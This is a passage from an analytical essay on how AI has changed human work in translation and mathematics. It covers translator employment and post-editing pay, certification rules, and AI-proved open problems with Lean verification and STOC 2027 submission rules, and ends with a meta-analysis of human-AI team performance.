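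They found that pattern. According to Coconote's notes on the study, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly for each additional percentage point of machine translation use. In an essay for the Convoco foundation, Frey estimates that about 28,000 fewer jobs for translators and interpreters appeared between 2010 and 2023 than would have otherwise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts fewer than 80,000 such jobs in the US, so the missing jobs would equal more than a third of the current total. Most of this loss would have been invisible at the time because it consisted of hiring that never happened.

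Areas where people use Google Translate a lot may differ in other ways, such as having more recent immigrants. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts use of the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They then ran placebo tests, looking for the effect where there should be none. Both checks supported the original result.

The effect extended beyond translators. Frey reports that employers posted fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese in areas that used machine translation heavily. The decline was milder in IT and engineering. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), a column on the same research, describes the decline as a general fall in demand for foreign language skills.

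The study measures use indirectly, through interest in Google Translate, which can come from a tourist looking up a menu as well as from a company translating its website. Only the company might otherwise have hired a translator. Because translators can work remotely, the comparison understates the loss if firms in high-use cities stop buying from translators in low-use cities, and overstates it if work moves from high-use cities to low-use ones. The figure of 28,000 comes from applying these local differences to the whole country, so it is less certain than the finding that employment grew more slowly where use was higher.

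wxrks' *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators*, a blog post from a translation software company, suggests that the missing jobs may have moved abroad. Some probably did. But work that moves abroad should often pass through online freelance platforms, and machine translation reduced work there as well. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* examined one large platform around Google's switch to neural networks, and found that human translators completed fewer jobs afterwards. An earlier abstract on the same question, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)*, reports a considerable drop in jobs for the languages that the new system covered, with standardised texts hit harder than creative ones.

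### Employment and pay since ChatGPT

In June 2024, Michigan Public reported that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" had not arrived. The figures look worse now. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of US translators has fallen markedly over the past five years, and their share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak. Their typical wages are now consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time.

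That average includes some very high earners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median for translators and interpreters at $59,440 in May 2024, still above the $49,500 median for all workers. But the Financial Times notes that its figures cover only employees. Freelancers, who do much of the world's translation, have no long-term contracts to slow the decline. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

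US spending on translation held up better than translators' pay, but it still fell by roughly 6% in real terms between 2012 and 2021. Frey says the industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion over that period, an increase of about 10%. Consumer prices rose by 18%.

Translation rates have also fallen in China. Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026) reports that high-end written translation cost 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters in 2017, and that 150 to 200 yuan or less is now common. Machine translation was only one cause. The pandemic stopped international events in 2020, and foreign companies later cut back in China. The Chinese translation industry's output fell in 2025, according to an industry report cited in Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026). The figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the revenue may have moved to them.

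Governments are cutting back too. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) notes that Canada's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut its workforce by 25% by 2030. Canadian law requires federal institutions to publish in English and French, which sustains demand for translated text but not necessarily for translators.

### How post-editing works

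Many translators now spend part of their time post-editing, which means correcting machine-translated text instead of translating from scratch. An agency runs the client's file through a translation program. The translator then opens the result in software that shows the original and the machine's version side by side, usually one sentence or subtitle per row.

For each row, the editor reads both versions and accepts, corrects or retranslates the machine's. The editor also checks names, numbers and the client's preferred terms, and looks for words the machine has translated inconsistently. Some clients want only "light" post-editing, which fixes errors of meaning. Others want "full" post-editing, which should make the text read as well as a human translation.

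Agencies pay less for editing machine translations than for translating from scratch because they expect editing to go faster. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency used to pay $5 per minute of video and now pays $1.50. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in her field had cut their per-word rates by about half.

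Suppose a 40-minute episode takes six hours to translate from scratch. At the old rate it pays $200, or about $33 an hour. At the new rate it pays $60, so the translator has to finish in 1.8 hours to earn the same hourly pay. A translator who needs four hours earns $15 an hour, even though post-editing has saved two hours of work. Huxiu reports that some Chinese agencies have also stopped paying for repeated text.

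Experienced translators also find post-editing tiring and dull. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that checking properly means reading both texts closely at the same time. He called it "two or three times harder than pure translation work". A sentence can be fluent but mistranslated, so the editor can't rely on awkward phrasing to find mistakes. Čermoch said that post-editing removes all the parts of the job he loves.

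Surveys suggest these complaints are common. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2022 survey by the French translators' association in which 57% of respondents refused post-editing because it was uninteresting or badly paid. In a UK survey published in 2025, post-editing averaged 23.5% of respondents' work, and those who did more of it were less likely to consider their pay fair.

Translators seem to mind AI less when they can choose how to use it. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities* (Mao and Zheng, 2026) draws on interviews with 41 translators and survey responses from 268. Those who relied heavily on AI for work that needs expertise tended to have a weaker professional identity, a measure that covered job satisfaction, use of skills and social status. The survey analysis excluded 84 people who did not use generative AI, so it left out many of those likely to dislike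 it most.

### Whether less skilled workers are taking over

Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times reports that people with less skill and experience are replacing experienced translators who refuse post-editing. This is plausible because correcting a decent draft requires less writing ability than producing one. But the evidence comes mainly from interviews with experienced translators, who have reason to think poorly of their replacements.

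Bowker and Rodrigues's survey of members of Quebec's professional association, conducted in November and December 2025, supports the first half of the claim. Respondents generally agreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and 29.4% of the 197 who answered the question were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Almost half of those who gave their experience had worked as translators for more than 20 years, so the profession would lose a lot of skill if they left.

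The survey provides little evidence about who would replace them. Only 175 of about 2,750 members completed it, and almost all were certified translators. An untrained person doing cheap post-editing online would not belong to the association. People upset about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

Newcomers, however, seem to have fewer chances to learn the work. According to Huxiu's article, clients in China now choose people with years of experience, and the simple jobs on which beginners used to learn have become scarce or very badly paid. In Quebec, nearly half of the 48 respondents who could supervise student placements had become less willing to do so or no longer would.

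The Financial Times' and Huxiu's accounts could both be accurate. Post-editing may let less skilled people do a given job while the number of jobs falls, so that few of those people can make a living. The Financial Times would then be describing who gets the cheapest work, and Huxiu who can build a career. Agencies could settle the question by publishing their post-editors' qualifications and experience over several years, along with the number of errors clients found.

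### When buyers stop paying for a check

The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing, in which a person finds and fixes the machine's mistakes, because they are satisfied with the machine's output alone. In China, machines alone now complete nearly 30% of translation jobs, according to the report cited by Southern Metropolis Daily. Another 40% or so go to post-editors.

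A company can reasonably stop paying an editor who still improves its translations. Suppose a serious mistake in a product manual would cost the company $1,000, and an editor who would catch every such mistake charges $30 per manual. If 5% of machine-translated manuals contain one, the editor prevents $50 of losses per manual on average and is worth hiring. If a better machine lowers the rate to 2%, the same editor prevents only $20 of losses, which is less than the fee.

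Buyers often have to guess that error rate, because they can't read the translation. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a system that was clearly instructed to translate a film dialogue into Kazakh but produced fluent Russian. Three automatic quality measures ranked the Russian above the correct Kazakh versions. Across 3,277 documents, choosing translations by these measures alone would have selected 162 in the wrong language. A person who knew Kazakh would have caught the error at once, as would a simple language-identification program, which the researchers added to fix the problem.

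Machines are also taking over harder kinds of checking. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) had language models find errors in specialised translations and then correct them. Scores generally improved on one automatic measure, but results on another were more mixed. Automatic measures can miss the same errors as the systems they score, and Kim and colleagues found that none of the eight measures they tested reliably detected wrong names in the reference translation. Human editors are still useful, but buyers will pay for them only where a mistake is expensive.

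People may produce better translations by editing a machine's draft than by translating from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to score translations, and human post-editing had the best average rank, 1.3, compared with 13.3 for human translation from scratch. But the model may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the original's structure, as post-edited ones tend to. Without human ratings, the result is weak evidence that editors add quality, and it doesn't show that buyers would pay for it.

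### Certified translation and reserved titles

A mistranslation can have serious consequences in a court case or an immigration application, and authorities often want a named person to take responsibility for the translation. US immigration rules, for example, require translators of foreign documents to certify that their English translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate the document. In Germany and many other countries, courts or ministries appoint sworn translators for official documents.

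These rules protect the signature more than the act of translating. A translator can usually correct a machine's draft and sign it. They have to check it carefully, since a false certificate can have legal consequences. But the work takes less time than before, so the same number of documents may support fewer translators.

A reserved title gives weaker protection. Quebec reserves the title "certified translator" for members of its professional association, but anyone may translate for a living without it. A client who doesn't care about the title can therefore hire someone else or use a machine. In Bowker and Rodrigues' survey, 91.9% of the respondents who gave their status were certified translators, but reports of lost work were common. The title may have helped some of them keep clients, but it didn't protect them from the wider decline.

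US health care has a rule aimed directly at unchecked machine translation. It belongs to the 2024 regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. If a hospital or insurer uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three cases:

- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
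- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A surgical consent form would clearly need review, while a parking notice probably would not. The rule took effect in July 2024. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the regulations on gender identity but left the translation requirement in place.

The rule requires human post-editing even where buyers would prefer to skip it. How much work this creates depends on enforcement, because a hospital may not notice a bad translation until a patient complains.

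### Literary translation

Literary translators have to choose among versions that are all accurate, which requires taste. Languagehat's *More on AI Translation* gives an example from the translator Daniel Hahn, the French question "T'es fatigué, toi?" It means "Are you tired?" and shows that the person addressed is male. In the novel Hahn was translating, it also marks a shift from formal to informal address between two characters. English has only one common word for "you", so the translator has to convey the shift in some other way or omit it.

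Many translators assumed that literary translation was off-limits to AI, according to Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary* (2025). In Kocmi and colleagues' study, machines did better on fiction than on any other kind of text, which might suggest otherwise. But the English story was amateur fiction from a fan website, and the researchers did not select it for difficulty as they did with other texts. They also warn that counting errors can reward a correct translation that misses the author's voice.

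*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) supports that warning. In its experiment, students rated professional translations above those of the best language models only about 42% of the time when they marked errors, but about 82% of the time when they chose the best and worst versions. People can apparently recognise a better literary translation without being able to point to mistakes in the others.

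Readers normally see only one version of a translation, and they may not miss what a professional would have added. In *The Impact of Post-Editing and Machine Translation on Creativity and Reading Experience*, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2020) gave each of 88 Catalan readers one of three versions of a short story: a human translation, a post-edited machine translation or raw machine output. Readers of the raw version had a clearly worse experience. The human translation scored highest for engagement and the post-edited one scored slightly higher for enjoyment, but the differences between those two were not statistically significant.

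With about 29 readers per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, because a gap between two versions would have to be about half a standard deviation to be two standard errors above zero. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral therefore ran a larger study, *To Be or Not to Be* (2024), in which 223 people read a Kurt Vonnegut story in Catalan or Dutch. Catalan readers gave the human translation the highest scores. Dutch readers preferred the post-edited version to the human one, and gave their highest scores for engagement and enjoyment to the English original. The skill of the individual translators may explain part of this difference, since each study tested only a few of them.

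The machine translations in both experiments came from systems older than today's language models, so the poor results for raw output are out of date. The results for post-editing are more relevant to literary translators' prospects. If readers can't reliably tell a post-edited novel from a fully human translation, publishers have little commercial reason to pay a person to translate from scratch. Readers might still care if the cover told them how the book was translated, but neither experiment tested that.

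Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, told a book fair in June 2026 that no proper publisher directly publishes machine-translated manuscripts. Some publishers are moving closer to doing so. In 2024, the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial of AI translation, followed by human editing, for commercial fiction. In November 2025, Amazon introduced a service that automatically translates self-published e-books. Many of those books would never have had a human translator, so the service may take less work from translators than the number of books it translates would suggest. Well-known literary authors, who can insist on a particular translator, seem likely to keep human translation longest.

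### Interpreting

Interpreters translate speech, either during pauses or while the speaker is still talking. They have to judge quickly under pressure, often choosing words before hearing the end of a sentence. In a hospital or a courtroom, they can also ask a speaker to repeat something or point out a misunderstanding. A machine that translates each sentence correctly may fail to detect that a patient has answered the wrong question.

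Interpreting seems to have lasted better than written translation. In the Chinese industry report, 73% of clients named in-person interpreting as a main need and 60% named written translation, while about 52% wanted AI translation. But Huxiu reports that interpreting orders have fallen by at least 20%, as organisers of small and medium-sized events use cheap AI subtitles instead.

The top of the market looks healthier. Anna, a translator in Huxiu's article, owns a small Chinese translation company. She now specialises in medicine and charges up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, while a day's interpreting cost 3,500 yuan in 2017. Her company earns 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, close to what it earned before the pandemic. Anna thinks AI can't replace interpreters in confidential meetings or high-level discussions. One successful company is weak evidence, though, and confidentiality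 may matter less once clients can run good translation software on their own machines.

Law protects some interpreting more directly than written translation. US federal courts must use a certified interpreter in many proceedings when one is reasonably available, and the Section 1557 regulations require health providers to offer qualified interpreters where patients need them. But a protected role can still be a poor job. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026) documents low pay, insecurity and weak bargaining power among interpreters in outsourced British public services.

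US employment figures combine interpreters with translators, so they can't show whether interpreters are doing better. If interpreting jobs held steady while the total fell, written translation jobs must have fallen by a larger percentage than the total. Separate counts would also give early warning if machine translation of live speech began to replace interpreters, as machine translation of text has replaced translators.

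### Why translators fared worse than radiologists

In most countries, anyone may sell a translation, and a buyer may use one that no human has seen. US hospitals, by contrast, generally need a physician's reading to get paid for a scan. This difference matters most when output becomes cheaper. More scans created more work for radiologists because each still needed a reading. Cheaper translation also led people to translate much more, including websites and reviews that nobody would have paid a human to translate. But machines could do that extra work alone, so it created few jobs.

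Translation is also easy to separate from the rest of a client's business. The client sends a file and gets another one back, so it can replace the translator with a program without reorganising. Many translators are freelancers, so a company can stop sending them work without dismissing anyone. Because machines learned to do their main task, translators have much less other work to move into than radiologists, most of whom do tasks that software can't take over, such as discussing results with doctors.

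Finally, many buyers are content with an imperfect translation. Someone reading a foreign news article can tolerate clumsy sentences and may not notice errors. Patients and hospitals have much more to lose from a missed cancer. Human translators have kept more of their role where translation errors carry similar risks, as in surgical consent forms or court evidence.

The legal difference between radiologists and translators probably matters most where their jobs are most alike. A radiologist who reads scans from home, like a translator, receives a file and sends one back, and software can already do part of that work. But a hospital that dropped this radiologist would lose its payment for the scan, while a company that drops its translator saves the fee.

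## Mathematics since AI began proving major open problems

Universities employ most research mathematicians and have long judged them largely by the theorems they prove. In 2026, AI took the lead in proving theorems. *Open No More*, by the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), reports that on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote that if the proofs held up, the field had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades.

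According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, which means it solved about 9% of them. It used roughly three hours of computing for each one it solved. People had solved none of the problems on the list, partly because it consisted of problems they were stuck on. The model is clearly better than mathematicians at settling precisely stated problems of this kind, but the result doesn't show whether it is better at deciding which problems are worth stating.

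Some famous problems remain open, including P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Such forecasts have a poor recent record, however. In January 2026, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, expected the Unique Games Conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years (Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*), but the October release included a proof of it.

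### Proofs with more and less human help

The new results needed very different amounts of human help, and Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT needed the least. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^*n* steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that for some fixed *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

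OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on October 26 that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The paper credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human intervention and lists Claude as the only author, according to 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). The website hosting the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

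People did more for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. Researchers had long believed that the number of steps had to grow essentially as *n*². An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for an algorithm that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. According to Aaronson, Anthropic then offered the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Williams compensation to write up the result and announce it themselves.

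Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, in number theory, was closer to a centaur team. Radar Digital reported in December that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the AI agents that produced it. His guidance could have been anything from choosing the problem to supplying a key idea. To find out how much his guidance improved the result, DeepMind would have to run the same agents on the same problem without him.

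### What a proof checker verifies

Several of these results come with a proof in Lean, a language and program for checking proofs. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct. A user writes the theorem, the definitions it relies on and every step of the proof in Lean's language. The program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If it accepts the proof, the formal theorem holds, even if no person can follow the argument.

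Large Lean projects used to need teams of volunteers to fill in the details. AI models now write Lean proofs and are already taking over much of this fairly new kind of work.

Someone still has to check that the formal theorem matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³. If the person writing it in Lean leaves out the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a disproof of the misstated theorem. For 3-SAT, the mistake could be in the definition of a step. If an enormous calculation counted as one step, any problem would look easy.

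This check is much smaller than checking the proof because it covers only the statement and its definitions. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider did it for OpenAI's 3-SAT result. The Lean theorem correctly expresses the intended result, but its limit on the running time is weaker than the one in the printed paper. The weaker limit still refutes the exponential time hypothesis.

Anthropic left more of this work to AI. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The headline could mislead readers, because Lean itself checks the logic of the formal proof. The AI models checked whether the two versions matched. Copies of one model might make the same mistake in that comparison, which could leave an error in the printed paper without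 making the formal theorem false.

Lean also can't determine whether a theorem matters. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best 3-SAT algorithm tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, so nobody will use it to solve a real problem. But 凤凰网 reports that hundreds of papers had assumed the exponential time hypothesis to show that other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer work. Someone has to work out which of their conclusions can be proved another way.

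### Who explains the proofs

A mathematician can check every step of a proof without understanding why it works. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes doing this as a graduate student in 1985. After many hours with a difficult manuscript, he began presenting the details to his adviser, Michael Sipser. Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, but Fortnow had none to offer.

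OpenAI's papers needed a lot of explaining. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, told her husband, Aaronson, that the proof was too badly written to read without AI help. She spent weeks studying it with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, then gave two talks at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. She now describes the proof's main innovation as a new way of encoding information, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test".

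The 3-SAT result got a clearer explanation much faster. By October 28, two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that gave up some of the algorithm's speed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends starting with O'Donnell's paper. According to Torres's *No. 031* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao also announced a public site where specialists can revise OpenAI's write-ups.

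This is good evidence that mathematicians want explanations and that people can provide them, but weaker evidence that people will keep this role, because AI can explain proofs too. Fortnow had Claude rewrite the Unique Games paper and thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does. A direct test would be to give researchers either a human's or an AI's explanation of the same proof, then ask them to adapt the argument to a new problem.

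It is also unclear who will pay for the work. US hospitals generally have to pay for each scan to be read, but universities don't have to pay anyone to explain a proof that Lean has accepted. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which opposes a Caltech event where participants use AI on open problems, complains that mathematicians verify and explain AI companies' results without pay or credit.

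Aaronson sees drawbacks in both companies' approaches. OpenAI's release set off a race to explain messy proofs, which may be thankless work. Anthropic's arrangement for 3SUM gave the researchers time and compensation, but let a private company choose who would present the result.

Some mathematicians don't want AI companies working on their problems. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to OpenAI's release because mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replies that anyone may try to solve an open problem, and that nobody could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers have similar models. Mathematicians control their conferences and job appointments, much as a chess federation can keep engines out of its tournaments, but they can't control who proves a theorem.

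### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The programme committee worried about a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. It adopted several rules as experiments for the 2027 conference:

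- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the paper.
- The organisers post every submission publicly.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how.

STOC submissions roughly doubled despite the cap. The conference received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The STOC list shows 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would read about 50. The cap may have kept the total from rising further, but it does not stop a thousand newcomers from sending one paper each.

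Fortnow supports naming authors because someone has to take responsibility for a paper. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says the cap may hurt students whose advisers write many papers. The video should show that at least one author understands the work, and it makes it more trouble to generate papers from a few prompts. But he worries that the video will disadvantage non-native English speakers and bring in reviewers' unconscious biases.

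The instructions for reviewers make that worry more serious. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says reviewers don't have to watch the videos, since watching them all would take about 700 hours. Yet a reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A recorded talk is also an imperfect test of understanding. Authors can prepare it with AI, and nobody can interrupt to ask a question, although unanswered questions were one of the committee's main concerns. A short live interview would be a better test but would take even more of reviewers' time.

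Fortnow and Gasarch disagree about disclosing AI use. Fortnow would require a statement about AI in every paper, even if the authors used none. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what anyone is supposed to do with the information if it doesn't affect whether STOC accepts the paper.

Omer Reingold, a Stanford computer scientist, thinks adjustments like these can't be the whole response. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026), he describes slight changes to publication rules as a form of "bargaining", in which academics hope their work can stay more or less the same. The *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio for another leading conference in the field, asks researchers the broader question of whether selecting the best papers should remain a priority, alongside spreading results, exchanging ideas and introducing young researchers.

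### Testing what job candidates understand

Universities have a similar problem when they hire. A long list of papers used to be reasonable evidence that a candidate could do research, but AI can now produce much of such a list. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes two guidelines that a group of theory faculty has proposed. The first is that hiring committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. The second is that they should test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example through a talk at the blackboard.

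Fortnow broadly supports the guidelines, partly because other evidence is becoming less reliable. Candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once committees judge them on those disclosures, and many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. He suggests that an AI interviewer could test candidates' understanding, but expects departments to be uneasy about it. If departments used one, judging whether a person understands a proof would no longer be an entirely human job.

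Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says that many European committees and funding agencies already judge candidates on a few chosen papers. That makes the three-work limit look practical, but also suggests that it has merits unrelated to AI. A drawback of the July 2026 cutoff is that someone with ten earlier papers can submit them all, while a student who started publishing in August can submit only three.

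Testing understanding makes sense if the job requires it. Aaronson argues that it does, because people who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do new things, some of practical value. He concedes that this reason doesn't apply to anyone happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, similarly says fewer economists may know their field's basic ideas once AI can supply the right answer. He finds this disturbing but still expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits.

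### Which roles have evidence behind them

A few months after AI began proving major open problems, explaining is the human role with the most evidence of persisting. Researchers needed help understanding the new proofs, and people such as O'Donnell and Moshkovitz provided it, though partly with AI.

Human authors now vouch for results more because rules require it than because it is necessary. STOC requires authors to be human, which would exclude Anthropic's 3-SAT paper as published, even if its proof is correct. But researchers accepted the result without waiting for a human author to vouch for it. Fortnow wrote on October 28 that he hadn't checked OpenAI's proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Two companies had announced refutations, and people he trusted had posted simpler proofs. Human vouching still helped, but it came from readers instead of authors.

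The evidence on teaching is mostly about jobs. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) reports that quite a few departments are advertising several positions even though computer science enrolment is falling. Fortnow suspects that new AI degree programmes explain the hiring, and advises candidates to show that they can teach AI. This demand may keep theorists employed, but it is for AI courses and may not extend to mathematics. It also doesn't show that students learn more from a person than from a machine.

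Many mathematicians hope to keep the role of choosing problems, but it has the least evidence behind it. People had posed the problems in OpenAI's release, so their choices shaped what AI proved, but that doesn't show that people choose better than AI would. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, write that the responsibility for judging a result's value has to "remain human", which is a statement about what should happen. Reingold is more cautious in *A Subversive Message of Hope* (2026). He says he has no secret list of things that people will always do better, and bases his hope on his colleagues' creativity.

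The disclosures that Gasarch finds pointless could help test this. If authors recorded whether a person or an AI posed each question, researchers could check several years later which questions led to more new work. The records would be most reliable if hiring committees ignored them, since candidates would then have less reason to claim an AI's question as their own.

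## What the cases share and where they differ

Human work lasted in all six fields, but not for the same reason in each. The table shows what happened to each kind of work and the main reason all or part of it persists. "Result" means people still improve the outcome, "rule" means a law, contract or regulation reserves the work for them, "preference" means buyers or audiences want a person, and "demand" means cheaper output created more work.

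| | Preparation | Judgment under pressure | Accountability | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Lasted: result, rule | Lasted: rule, preference | Grew: rule | Unclear |
| Go | Lasted: rule | Lasted: rule, preference | Little evidence | May have shrunk |
| Poker | Lasted: rule | Lasted: rule | Grew: rule | Doesn't apply |
| Radiology | Grew: result | Grew: demand, rule | Lasted: rule | Doesn't apply |
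| Translation | Little evidence | Shrank: rule | Lasted: rule | Lasted: result, preference |
| Mathematics | Lasted: reason untested | May grow: rule | Lasted: rule | Lasted: reason untested |

In the table's radiology row, preparation means testing AI software on a hospital's own patients. Judgment under pressure means interpreting in the translation row and questioning job candidates live in the mathematics row. The accountability that grew in chess and poker belongs to the officials who decide whether someone has cheated.

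Rules appear as a reason in 14 of the 24 cells, and no other reason appears in more than three. But the rules exist for different reasons. Chess and Go federations ban engines to protect a contest that audiences enjoy, so a stronger engine gives them no reason to lift the ban. American payment rules for scans rest largely on doubts about whether software is safe on its own, and better software could remove those doubts.

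The table makes human work look safer than it was. No cell is marked "vanished", partly because its four columns cover the kinds of work people expect to survive. Machines took over much of the routine written translation, the tactical checking that chess seconds used to do, and the proving of many precisely stated theorems, but these tasks don't fit neatly into the four columns.

### Whether teams beat their stronger member

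Few roles in the table persist because people still improve the result, and experiments in other fields suggest that this reason is rare more generally. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled data included 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

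Hedges' *g* measures each difference as the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.64 means the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
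| Team against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, people stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average human-AI teams did worse than their stronger member would have alone. Results differed by a statistically significant amount between decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Creation tasks showed a gain, but it rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

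The results depended more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so someone who judged the AI's advice poorly could make the team's results much worse.

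Part of the average loss may come from comparing the combination with whichever partner scored higher. If the two partners are equally good, the one that happens to score higher will look better than it is. With 50 people in each group, luck would raise the higher score by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That could explain at most a third of the average loss, and very little of the −0.54 when the AI was stronger, because the gap between the partners was usually larger in those cases.

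Results also varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation reflected real differences rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) adds that most of the experiments predate today's language models and that many used simple classifiers.

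A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and reaches much the same result. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and people checked samples of their work. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better partner working alone (*g* = −0.35). The change from the earlier −0.23 is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that teams have become worse relative to their stronger member.

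The second figure also rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) tested the AI alone, but the gains it reports are relative to people working without AI. Those gains were 16 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and 24 with GPT-4o.

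Teams did relatively better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test further, because they examined many factors without correcting for the number of tests. But it fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that dividing cases between radiologists and AI worked better than showing radiologists the AI's answers.

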